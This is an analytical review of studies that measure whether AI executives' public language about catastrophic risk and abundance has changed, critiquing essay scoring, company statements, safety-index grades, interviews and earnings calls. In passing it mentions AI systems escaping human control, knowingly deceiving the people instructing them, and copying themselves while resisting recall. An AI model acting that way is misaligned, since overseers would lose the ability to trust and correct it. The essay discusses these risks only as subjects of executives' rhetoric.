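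The number of rises should change a careful reader's view very little, but the essays may still have become more optimistic. A study this small would probably miss a real trend of moderate size, and the rises for Pichai and Khosla are large.

### Different occasions, different scores

Besides chance, another problem is that the two pieces in each pair often had different purposes. Altman's pair is the clearest example. In July 2024 he wrote an article for *The Washington Post* about who would control AI, and two months later he published *The Intelligence Age* on his own website. His adherence score rose by 46 points between them, compared with 35 points over five years for Pichai and 33 over seven for Khosla.

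Pérez-Urbina presents Altman's jump as an example of how quickly language can change, but it is at least as good an example of how much one person's scores vary from piece to piece. Altman's score moved 46 points in a single summer, so the 35-point change between two pieces by Pichai could have occurred without a five-year trend.

He himself warns that differences between one author's texts "do not necessarily indicate a trend or a fundamental shift in their convictions", particularly when the texts are close together in time. Elsewhere he is less careful, and says the overall rise seems to be a strategic adaptation to a changing political climate. He also suggests sincere enthusiasm about better technology as a cause, and his scores can't distinguish between the two.

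The way he chose the texts made the problem worse. He first ranked people by how much they had written and on how many separate dates, and kept those who scored above the midpoint of the combined scale. For each person, he then preferred two pieces of different types, such as a book chapter and a newspaper article. He considered how closely a piece dealt with AI and how long it was only after that. Choosing different types of text helps show the range of an author's views, but it is poorly suited to measuring change, because it means many of the paired pieces were written for different occasions.

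*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), one of his pair of texts, has the lowest score in the corpus. In this speech to governments at the United Kingdom's summit, he explained Anthropic's rules for which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. He talked about biological weapons and systems that escape human control, and mentioned the benefits of AI only in his last sentence. This emphasis is hardly surprising, since he had been invited to a safety summit and was describing a safety policy.

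The other text in the pair is Amodei's optimistic essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote at the start that he would try to sketch what the upside of AI might look like. He also wrote that most people underestimate both how good the upside could be and how bad the risks could be. He could have written both texts while holding these same two opinions throughout.

Length probably exaggerates the contrast, because a few paragraphs can give a short text an extreme score, while longer texts tend to average out. The speech and *The Intelligence Age*, which have the lowest and highest scores in the corpus, are both about 1,000 words long. A sentence worth two points moves the score of a text that long by two, but it moves the score of *Machines of Loving Grace*, at about 14,000 words, by about 0.14.

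Pichai's pair is better evidence, since it spans the launch of ChatGPT and both pieces deal with policy. The emphasis did change between them. His 2020 article for the *Financial Times* explained why Google thought AI needed regulation. *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025) is mostly about achievements, such as predicting protein structures, adding more than 110 languages to Google Translate and forecasting floods in over 100 countries. He gave inaccuracy, deepfakes and the effect on jobs a few sentences near the end. In 2020 he wrote that good regulation would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In 2025 he wanted policy that addressed risks "without stymying innovation", and he preferred filling gaps in existing laws to writing entirely new ones.

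The Paris summit where he spoke, however, largely celebrated AI's potential, unlike the two summits before it, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Pérez-Urbina notes that the American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Amodei and Pichai were both addressing governments at summits, yet their speeches sit near opposite ends of the scale. Some of that gap comes from differences between the two men, and some from the purpose of each meeting, since one was called to discuss safety and the other to discuss action. Pérez-Urbina otherwise left out spoken material, and included these speeches only because the companies posted the transcripts online.

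He excluded speech because he thought it was too long, too vague and too hard to analyse in the time he had, which is understandable for one person coding by hand. But the rule kept out Musk and Hassabis, and it is hard to say how their absence affects the results. Musk was still warning of annihilation in early 2025 and would presumably have lowered the later scores. Zuckerberg, who was also left out, was more dismissive of the risks and might have raised them.

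The corpus's closing date also matters. Pérez-Urbina gathered his texts in March 2025, just after the Paris summit. In January 2026, Amodei published what Kahn described as a warning about AI's "imminent risks". If that essay had been paired with the earlier *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's score might well have fallen. If rises and falls were equally likely, four or more rises out of seven would occur half the time. Pichai's rise looks more durable, because he was still enthusiastic in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026), a year later at the next summit in New Delhi. Nobody has published scores for either 2026 text.

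### A technical remedy counts as faith in technology

Adherence to the doctrine is also an awkward measure of optimism, because proposing a technical fix for a risk adds more PRO points than admitting the risk adds ANTI points. An author who does both therefore scores one point higher than if they had never mentioned the risk.

Suppose a 2,000-word essay contains 20 warnings about AI escaping human control, each followed by a sentence calling for better methods of inspecting what goes on inside the system. The warnings add 20 ANTI points and the remedies add 40 PRO points, or 10 and 20 per 1,000 words. This gives an adherence of +10, which makes the writer look like a moderate believer in technology. If he calls for new laws after each warning instead, he is just as frightened, but ANTI rises to 30 per 1,000 words, PRO falls to zero, and his adherence is −30.

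This suits Pérez-Urbina's purpose, since someone who wants to fix AI with more technology does trust technology. But a rise in adherence doesn't necessarily mean that executives worry less. AI companies employ many people to work on technical safety, and an executive's score could rise because he became more worried about loss of control and spoke more often about the research meant to prevent it.

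The boundary between technical and non-technical remedies is also unclear. Amodei's speech called for outside experts to attack the models to find weaknesses, stronger security and regular testing. A coder could treat any of these as technical work or as company policy. Moving one sentence from the non-technical code to the technical one removes two ANTI points and adds two PRO points, which raises the score of a speech of about 1,000 words by four. Six such changes would raise the lowest score in the corpus from about −23 to just above zero.

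The way he codes acknowledgements causes a smaller problem of the same kind. A writer who says that AI could cause a catastrophe gets an ANTI point, while one who says that critics fear a catastrophe gets a PRO point. Pérez-Urbina does this because people often attribute a worry to others to distance themselves from it. But journalists and academics also write this way, so an executive who adopted their habits would score closer to the doctrine without changing his mind.

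Kahn recommended Amodei's 2026 essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Much of the essay's score on this scale would also depend on those remedies.

### Two essays from the same autumn

The obvious way to control for occasion is to compare texts written for the same one. Emilio Barkett of Columbia University came close to doing this in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, released in February 2026. Barkett chose *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* partly because they matched closely in date, genre and audience, noting that a shareholder letter and congressional testimony would differ simply because they are different kinds of text.

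The method was close reading, with no codebook and no counts. Although Amodei's essay is more than ten times as long as Altman's and far more hedged, Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises people who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
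- Each presents advanced AI as the next step in a story already under way. Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" in a line that runs from the Stone Age through farming and industry, so that it seems to follow by itself and not from decisions by companies and investors.
- Each admits that there are risks without letting them limit the forecast. Altman concedes that "it will not be an entirely positive story", and in the same sentence says that the upside is "so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work through the risks.
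- Each makes his company seem necessary while barely mentioning it. Anthropic appears twice in Amodei's essay, and neither author discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett concludes that these moves come at least partly from the two companies' position. Altman and Amodei have different temperaments and compete with each other, so their essays would probably differ more if they reflected only personality or marketing. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared commercial pressure may explain some of the similarity.

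Comparing two essays in the same genre rules out genre as the cause of their differences, but not of their similarities, which are what Barkett reports. Perhaps anyone who writes a long public essay about a wonderful future begins by promising not to exaggerate, tells a story about progress and deals briskly with the objections. Showing that these moves come from running an AI company would require a similar essay by somebody who doesn't run one. Barkett acknowledges that there is no directly comparable company to serve as a contrast, but an essay by an economist or a science writer making the case for AI might do.

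Pérez-Urbina, whose corpus includes both essays, scored *The Intelligence Age* as more one-sided in favour of technology than any other piece except, possibly, Andreessen's manifesto. He presented *Machines of Loving Grace* as a model of "benign techno-optimism", in which high hopes come with real counterarguments, including doubts that progress is automatic and remedies that don't depend on technology. Barkett thinks that Amodei's concessions in the same essay don't meaningfully affect its argument, and that he presents the arrival of advanced AI as inevitable.

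Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree partly because they use different methods. Pérez-Urbina counts how many sentences an author spends on each side, so Amodei's long discussions of obstacles count in his favour. Barkett judges that those discussions don't change the forecast. They also disagree about what the words mean. Amodei wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". One reader can take that as a denial of inevitability and another as a slightly softened claim of it. Neither study had a second coder, who might have shown how often readers disagree about such lines.

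Barkett's comparison can't show whether executives have become more optimistic, because both essays come from the same autumn. Barkett lists tracking the companies' visions over time as future work. If, as the explanation suggests, the position of these companies inclines their leaders to write this kind of essay, it should continue to do so for as long as the position lasts. Amodei was still running Anthropic when he published his long warning in January 2026. An analyst would have to check whether that essay makes some of the same moves, as it may, but the habit of presenting every risk as part of a hopeful forecast would be harder to find in it.

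A better test would compare essays by the same author in the same genre at different dates, and enough essays already exist for a small one. Altman's 2015 essay on machine intelligence and *The Intelligence Age*, from 2024, were both personal essays for a general audience. He devoted most of the first to the danger and almost none of the second. Of Amodei's two long essays, the 2024 one focused on AI's promise and the 2026 one on warning about its risks. In roughly the same genre, then, Altman became more optimistic in print and Amodei less so. But Altman's job also changed between his essays, from investing in start-ups to running OpenAI, while Amodei's stayed the same.

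## What do studies of company statements show?

Chief executives write few long essays, but their companies regularly publish blog posts, research papers, policy documents and tax returns. Researchers and journalists have coded these too, and readers often take the results as a sign of what the chief executive thinks. Company documents provide far more text to study, but it is less clear whose views they express.

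### How often companies write about risk

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported that the ban could hurt the finances of the whole American AI industry. Critics said Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by talking so much about danger, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of "ridiculous fearmongering". Soon afterwards the Financial Times published Clara Murray's comparison of how often Anthropic and OpenAI had used the language of risk that year.

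According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the analysis covered official statements, social media posts and contributed articles, and combined each company's words with those of its chief executive. Anthropic and Amodei used terms related to risk, regulation and safety five times per 1,000 words on average, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. That is about eight to one, although rounding means the true ratio could be anywhere from seven to ten. Digital Today gives the number of mentions for three of the terms:

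| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |
| "safeguard" | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |

Digital Today doesn't list the other terms or give the number of words searched, but its figures imply a minimum word count for each company. Anthropic's three terms add up to 585 mentions, which at five per 1,000 words would require 117,000 words. OpenAI's 73 mentions at 0.6 per 1,000 would require about 122,000. Mentions of any other terms on the list would raise both word counts.

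Some of the mentions probably had nothing to do with dangerous AI. The Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was disputing the designation, so every statement that repeated the phrase would have added to the count for "risk". "Vulnerability" is the ordinary word for a flaw in software, and Mythos was known for finding such flaws, so a sentence praising the product could have counted as one about risk. Without "vulnerability", Anthropic still leads in combined mentions by about seven to one, so that word alone doesn't explain the gap.

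The mix of texts may matter more. Suppose two chief executives each write 10,000 words of essays containing 100 risk terms. One company publishes nothing else, so its rate is ten risk terms per 1,000 words. The other also publishes 90,000 words of product announcements with no risk terms, so its rate is one per 1,000, although both leaders wrote about risk equally often. A single long text can also raise a company's rate. Amodei's 20,000-word January essay would make up as much as a sixth of Anthropic's total words if the analysis included it.

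Even so, such details alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, and Anthropic very probably did write more about risk than OpenAI in early 2026. The kind of risk is harder to determine because the list mixed safety language with catastrophe language, so a promise of better safeguards and a prediction of disaster raised the rate equally. The analysis also covered only part of one year. In April, Altman mocked how Anthropic announced Mythos, comparing it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them. In September he warned the UN about losing control of AI, a change in tone that a count ending in June would have missed.

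*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, estimates from titles alone how much of each company's research deals with safety. It covers 59 posts by OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, 86 by Anthropic from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

The blogger used Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, to assign each title probabilities for three topics: safety, capabilities and other. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title rated 51% safety counts the same as one rated 99%. A title rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other counts as a no, even though safety is the most likely topic.

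He used these answers to fit a curve for each company, estimating the probability *p* that something it published on a given date was about safety. The curve is a spline made of straight segments joined end to end, so it can change direction but cannot jump. Such models usually fit the segments to the log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which keeps *p* between 0 and 1.

OpenAI's share of safety titles rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell. The blogger called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023. The counts are small, however. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one more safety title would raise a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

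The safety share of Anthropic's posts may also have fallen simply because the people building its products started publishing more, a possibility that *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raises. If a company publishes ten safety posts every year while its other posts rise from two to fifteen, the safety share falls from 83% to 40% without any cut in safety work. Anthropic also publishes many of its safety results only on a separate alignment blog, which the search appears to have missed.

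Even a perfect classifier of research titles would reveal little about what Amodei or Altman believes, because a title gives only the topic of the research, which a chief executive rarely chooses. A paper on monitoring AI systems might report that monitoring works, which should make readers less worried, or that it fails, which should make them more worried. Companies also keep much of their work on making models more capable secret, so safety can make up a very different share of their publications than of their work. That helps explain how Anthropic's share of safety titles could fall up to 2025 while its announcements in 2026 mentioned risk far more often than OpenAI's.

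### How companies write about safety

Counts of words and titles leave out what companies say about risk, so De and colleagues closely read 75 documents. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for any of seven words (harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility) and kept the top 25 relevant results for each company. By July 2025 they had 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and nine help or research documents.

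One researcher drafted the codes from a sample and revised them with a second researcher. Both then independently coded five more documents per company, discussed the results and revised the codes again, and they repeated this twice. After that, the first researcher coded everything alone. They settled differences by discussion and did not report intercoder reliability, as is normal for critical discourse analysis.

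De and colleagues found that all three companies described safety as a duty they shared with users, governments and researchers, but left unclear who would be responsible for actual harm. Google, for example, warned users against trusting a system's answers too much. The companies welcomed regulation but wanted it narrow, or "as surgical as possible" in Anthropic's words. They also presented safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which is true but also leads readers to expect failures after release.

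These documents routinely discussed catastrophe. Anthropic wrote about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and Google wrote about systems that knowingly deceive the people instructing them. Anthropic compared its testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Pichai, Google's chief executive, had given an upbeat speech in Paris five months before the collection closed, so an analyst who coded only his speeches would have formed a very different impression of the company from one who coded only its safety documents.

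The documents cannot show how much attention the companies gave to safety overall, because the search selected for documents about safety. They cannot show a trend either, because the researchers treated them as one body of text and a search engine may rank an old page above a new one. The researchers also started from the view that companies use talk of safety to gain authority. A reader who doesn't share that view might take Anthropic's "We know we can't do this work alone" as a statement of fact.

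OpenAI's tax returns give a more consistent series of statements, because as an American non-profit it has to answer the same question about its mission every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the answers for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What the mission statement said about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
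| 2021 | It will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | As in 2021, and it will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies how non-profits answer to the public, noticed the change while reviewing the latest return. He argued that it was a sign that profits have a higher priority than safety. Fortune (2026) then reported that every earlier return had contained the word "safely", but Willison's record shows that only two did. Even so, every earlier version had included a promise of "safe AI" in some form, and the 2024 version was the first to leave safety out altogether.

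OpenAI cut the word as part of a larger rewrite, however. The statement shrank from about 90 words in 2016 to 13 in 2024, and now says only that OpenAI wants "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's charter had given the mission in almost the same words since 2018. The rewrite also removed a promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which every previous revision had kept. OpenAI had agreed to become a more conventional for-profit business in October 2025, weeks before it filed, so it had an obvious reason to drop that promise whatever its leaders thought about the dangers of AI.

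The return covers 2024, but Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, so a chart arranged by tax year would place the change before the restructuring that probably prompted it. OpenAI also published its post on the potentially catastrophic risks of superintelligence in November 2025. An analyst could report that the company had become more worried or less worried, depending on which text they chose.

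The deletion of safety from OpenAI's mission statement is evidence about what OpenAI can be held accountable for. Willison notes that the tax authority can use the mission statement to judge whether a non-profit is keeping to its purpose. Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety on its website and that a safety committee can halt a release, but thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for a goal the mission omits.

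### Leaders and companies assessed together

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, has made the most direct attempt to track whether AI leaders talk about catastrophe. It grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced an edition on 2 December that covered eight companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July and covered nine.

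One of its 37 indicators, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers how often, specifically and prominently a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes. The institute's staff collect blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, then write a short entry with quotations for each company. They are supposed to leave out technical papers and formal safety policies, which other indicators cover.

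The indicator is one of ten in a domain called "Information Sharing". The others cover matters such as whether a company publishes its models' hidden instructions or has signed the European Union's code of practice. Seven outside experts receive the entries, and those assigned to a domain give each company one letter grade for the whole domain rather than scoring each indicator separately. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score.

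In July 2026 Anthropic received a B+ in this domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and xAI a D, despite Musk's long record of warnings. These grades don't show whose leaders spoke most openly about extreme risks, since one expert may have given most weight to leaders' warnings and another to published instructions. A rise from one edition to the next could come from any of the ten indicators, so only the written entries are relevant to how language has changed.

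In its December 2025 entry on OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute judged that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings". As evidence, it contrasted his 2023 remark about "lights out for all of us" with his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". The institute had already called his communications "slightly more optimistic" in the previous edition, from summer 2025.

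The July 2026 edition repeats the phrase "slightly more optimistic", but this adds little because the institute reuses old text. The entry still describes Altman's May 2025 testimony to Congress as "recent". The new material is mixed. In a speech at a summit in India, Altman suggested that people will probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it, which sounds relaxed. Meanwhile, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing plans to contain AI systems that copy themselves and are hard to recall.

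The judgement about Altman fits the record up to mid-2025, but it rests on a few selected quotations. The institute lists his 2015 remark about the end of the world without mentioning that he was half joking. The July edition covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it predates his September warning.

The Future of Life Institute found the opposite change in Amodei's case. It described his January essay as Anthropic's "sharpest public warning to date". A month later, Anthropic revised its policy on when to hold back dangerous models, replacing binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it did not promise to follow if other companies didn't. An analyst would probably conclude from the policy that Anthropic was growing less cautious and from the essay that Amodei was growing more alarmed.

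The entry on Meta shows how a company's language can shift because different people are speaking, even if none of them has changed his mind. In December 2025 the institute wrote that Meta and its leaders rarely addressed extreme risks, and quoted LeCun calling fears of extinction "complete B.S." In July 2026 it reported growing emphasis on catastrophic risk. By then LeCun had left, and the institute had replaced his quotation with a warning about biological weapons that Alexandr Wang, Meta's new AI chief, had published before he joined the company. The institute also cited Meta's updated safety policy as evidence, although its own rules exclude such policies from this indicator.

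The institute also has a stake in the subject, because it campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Another of its indicators is whether companies have endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence. Independent experts give the grades, but they work from evidence that the institute's staff selected.

### When a company's text can count as its chief executive's

The institute's entries treat leaders and their companies separately. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", while xAI's corporate communications did not discuss extreme risks. Hassabis regularly discusses them in interviews, but the leaders of Google, which owns his company, do not. Using those companies' statements as a proxy for Musk's or Hassabis's would therefore misrepresent both men.

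How much of a company statement an analyst can attribute to the chief executive depends on who wrote it, who signed it and whether the executive has repeated its claims elsewhere.

| Kind of text | Example | What can fairly be attributed to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on a personal website | Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* | The argument and its emphasis, although others may have edited it |
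| Post on the company's website under his name | Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* | The claims, made in his role as head of the company |
| Post with several named authors | OpenAI's May 2023 post on superintelligence | Agreement with the main points, but not the choice of a particular phrase |
| Unsigned company post | OpenAI's November 2025 post on catastrophic risk | Very little, unless he makes the same claims in his own name |
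| Research title | Any of the 378 titles that Gemini classified | Almost nothing |

A chief executive can usually block a company post he strongly disagrees with, so an unsigned text that stays on the website for years is weak evidence that he finds it acceptable, though not that he believes every sentence. Lawyers, policy staff and press officers also work on company texts, so a change in wording may reflect a change in who drafts them.

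Researchers can handle this by coding who wrote each text and reporting results separately for each group. If talk of catastrophe falls in unsigned posts but not in the chief executive's essays and interviews, the change is in the company's language rather than the executive's. De and colleagues wanted companies' official positions, so they tried to exclude pieces by individuals. Their collection is therefore a reasonable sample of how companies present safety, but it is a poor sample of what Altman, Amodei or Pichai thinks. The Financial Times analysis combined each company's language with its chief executive's, so the ratio between Amodei and Altman alone may be larger or smaller than the eight to one it reported.

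An executive's signature on a company document doesn't always show that the executive chose its wording. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, declaring under penalties of perjury that he had examined the return and believed it to be true, correct and complete. That makes him responsible for the mission statement without "safely" in it, but it doesn't show that he wrote the statement or decided to shorten it. His signature also covers a description of the year's work on the next page, which mentions the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

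## What do interviews, earnings calls and news reports add?

A study confined to essays would miss interviews and podcasts, which make up most of the record for some leaders. A chief executive's staff also have much less control over a three-hour podcast than over a company document. Pérez-Urbina suggests that Hassabis and Musk, who are both missing from his study of essays, exert their influence through interviews, podcasts and social media. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) quotes Hassabis comparing AI to nuclear energy in *Time* and calling deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous" in a video.

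### Answers depend on questions

In January 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Amodei and Hassabis together in Davos. She asked whether humanity would get through the technology's adolescence "without destroying ourselves", according to a podcast transcript from the World Economic Forum. Amodei replied, "This is a risk that if we all work together we can address." Within days he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported that he used slightly starker language in it than before and gave shorter timelines for some risks.

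Amodei's reply and the essay address the same subject at almost the same time, but they are hard to compare because in Davos Minton Beddoes raised the subject and the words about destruction were hers. A coder has to read her question to know what "a risk" in his answer refers to, and would then probably record catastrophe language, although Amodei might not have brought up the end of humanity if she hadn't asked.

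Researchers could deal with this by recording who raised each subject. An executive's warnings could double just because interviewers ask about extinction twice as often. But if he starts volunteering warnings when asked about products, he has changed what he chooses to say.

### Studies that code interviews

No published study appears to have coded AI leaders' interviews across years. *Method, Mind, and Morality* includes 30 interviews from 2021 and 27 from 2023, but these were research interviews with AI professionals, not public appearances by executives.

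The study closest in method is Chen's *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), which covers 85 YouTube interviews from 2016 to May 2026 with four commentators on economics and world affairs, none of them an AI leader. After a language model removed the interviewer's words, the interviews contain about 5,900 words each, about six times the length of Altman's *The Intelligence Age*. Chen tested whether the speakers sounded more certain in months when they were more negative. With a word list, the correlation for the investor Ray Dalio was 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. When a language model classified every sentence instead, the correlation fell to 0.21. Chen attributes the higher figure to the word list, which scored the phrase "never absolutely totally confident" as certain.

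That is a fault, but part of the fall probably has another cause. The formula Chen gives divides a month's keyword count by the average length of an interview, not by the total length of all that month's interviews. If Dalio gives five interviews in one month and one in another, and talks the same way throughout, the busier month scores five times as high for both negative and emphatic words. The two scores would then rise and fall together whatever he said. The language model's results are percentages of sentences, so they don't have this problem.

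Dalio's appearances were also spread very unevenly over time, with eight videos from 2016 to 2024 and 27 in the 16 months from February 2025. An AI leader's record may well be as uneven, with a few interviews from before ChatGPT and dozens from after it. A single unusual early interview could then determine the baseline.

Koçak and colleagues have the largest body of coded interviews about AI risk, and it includes Altman. They used all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and a third combined the summaries. The models then broke each guest's conclusions into five types of premise:

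- facts about the present or past
- forecasts
- causal claims, about what leads to what
- value judgements
- definitions

Altman and Dalio, who was also a guest, both expected jobs to disappear. Altman concluded that AI's effect on jobs was no cause for concern, while Dalio concluded that the loss of jobs to automation was an emergency. They disagreed about two causal claims, whether the gains would be widely shared and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. They also disagreed about two value judgements, whether the transition was desirable and whether it called for urgent policy. A count of optimistic and pessimistic sentences would have shown only that they disagreed.

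The models found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pessimists and optimists rarely disagreed about present facts. About two-thirds of their underlying disagreements were over causal claims and forecasts, which made up only about two-fifths of the premises.

To check the method, two doctoral students worked through 30 of the summaries and then reviewed what the models had extracted from them. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. By June 2026, using newer output from the same summaries, both accepted 196 of 200. This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary, but weaker evidence about what guests said on the podcasts, because the students didn't start from the transcripts and could have missed a warning that the summary left out. Reviewing a finished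 answer is also easier than reaching the same answer independently. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models supplied and the guest never stated.

Koçak and colleagues set out to map disagreement rather than change over time. Dalio was on episode 54 and Altman on episode 367, so their "debate" combines remarks made years apart. The summaries also can't be used to measure how often guests use catastrophe language, because they remove repetition. A guest who mentions extinction 20 times may end up with the same single conclusion as one who mentions it once.

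The study also leaves out the comparisons most relevant to change over time. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, then excluded 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, sometimes in different episodes. Some of these guests may have changed their minds between episodes, while others may have expressed both hope and fear in one conversation. Comparing the premises behind their conclusions would show which forecasts or causal claims had changed.

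The only result about change over time is that later episodes were slightly more likely to contain pessimistic conclusions. This runs against the idea of a general shift from talking about catastrophe to talking about abundance, but the guests also changed, and Fridman may have invited more pessimists.

### What executives tell investors

Most listed companies hold a call after releasing their quarterly results, in which executives give prepared remarks and then take questions from financial analysts. These calls are much easier to compare over time than podcasts, because the same companies hold them every quarter in the same format.

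Economists have traditionally distrusted such statements as "cheap talk". Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Text as Data in Economic Analysis*, argue that earnings calls deserve more trust, since the law penalises misleading statements, analysts challenge evasive answers, and investors can later check what the company did. Most of them also co-founded a start-up that provides tools for analysing the calls. They measure three things:

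- Exposure is the share of sentences that mention a topic.
- Risk is the share that mention both the topic and a synonym for risk or uncertainty.
- Sentiment is the number of positive sentences about the topic minus the number of negative ones, divided by all the sentences in the call.

Their synonyms for risk include "chance" and "prospect" because they wanted to capture good surprises as well as bad ones. A manager who says there is "a strong prospect" that AI will cut costs therefore adds to all three measures.

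In *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to earnings calls before and after ChatGPT's launch. A year after the launch, sentences mentioning AI had increased more than fivefold. More than 30% of them were optimistic, 10% were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. Companies also expressed more uncertainty about AI, but on an earnings call that could mean anything from a new competitor to a delayed software purchase, so it shouldn't be read as fear of human extinction.

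The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that the share of listed American companies that were positive about AI rose from almost none in 2016 to nearly 25% in the third quarter of 2025. Its measure of positivity depends partly on how much a company talks about AI, because the score divides the surplus of positive over negative words in AI sentences by the length of the whole earnings call. If a company goes from four sentences about AI to 40 in a call of the same length, with the same tone in each, its score rises tenfold. The economists designed the score this way to capture how much AI matters to a company, so the 25% is a poor measure of tone alone.

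Most of the optimism concerns the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) draws on about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 companies between 2000 and 2025, and uses a language model to classify sentences about productivity. About 95% of those that also mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of those that didn't. 95% of the AI sentences also described productivity as rising. This optimism resembles abundance language, but executives are promising better margins, a more modest and commercial benefit than cures for disease.

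Spending is a partial check on whether executives mean what they say. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024), by the same four economists, found that the surge of talk about AI had no matching rise in investment or research spending. Later, in the first three quarters of 2025, capital investment at the AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than at the others. Fortune (2026), reporting on the newer research, quoted Kalyani as saying, "We trust what people do, not what they say." But most of the growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and many of the other AI-positive companies hardly raised their spending. Heavy investment also reveals little about fear of catastrophe, because an executive who thinks AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous has good reason to expect it to be profitable too.

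The bigger limitation for a study of AI leaders is that the calls cover listed companies in general, including many that only use AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still private when the data ended in 2025, so Altman and Amodei are missing. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang run listed companies, but they never warned much, so their calls can't show whether the people who once warned of extinction have stopped.

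### Why news reports can't replace the speeches

News archives are a tempting record of what leaders have said because they are large, searchable and easy to sort by date. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. A program labelled each sentence about AI with "frames", which are standard types of situation with roles to fill. The Warning frame, for example, has a speaker and a topic. The researchers then selected the frames about danger, and two people classified 400 of the sentences that contained them.

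| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Average mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger (first coder, second coder) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |

Coverage grew about sixfold on these figures, although the figure in the paper's abstract is tenfold. The number of articles with a danger frame rose partly because articles contained more sentences about AI, which gave each one more chances to include such a frame. Danger frames also rose by about a quarter as a share of all frames, a measure that avoids this problem. The share of Warning frames roughly tripled, so the tone of the coverage very probably did become more alarmed.

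The growth in news coverage of AI's dangers doesn't show that executives talked about them more. Much of it came from coverage of specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and from vague references to danger. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that frames for statements and leadership became more common, which suggests that journalists were quoting experts and people in power more often. An executive who repeated his 2021 views word for word could have appeared in far more articles about danger in 2023 because more reporters were calling him.

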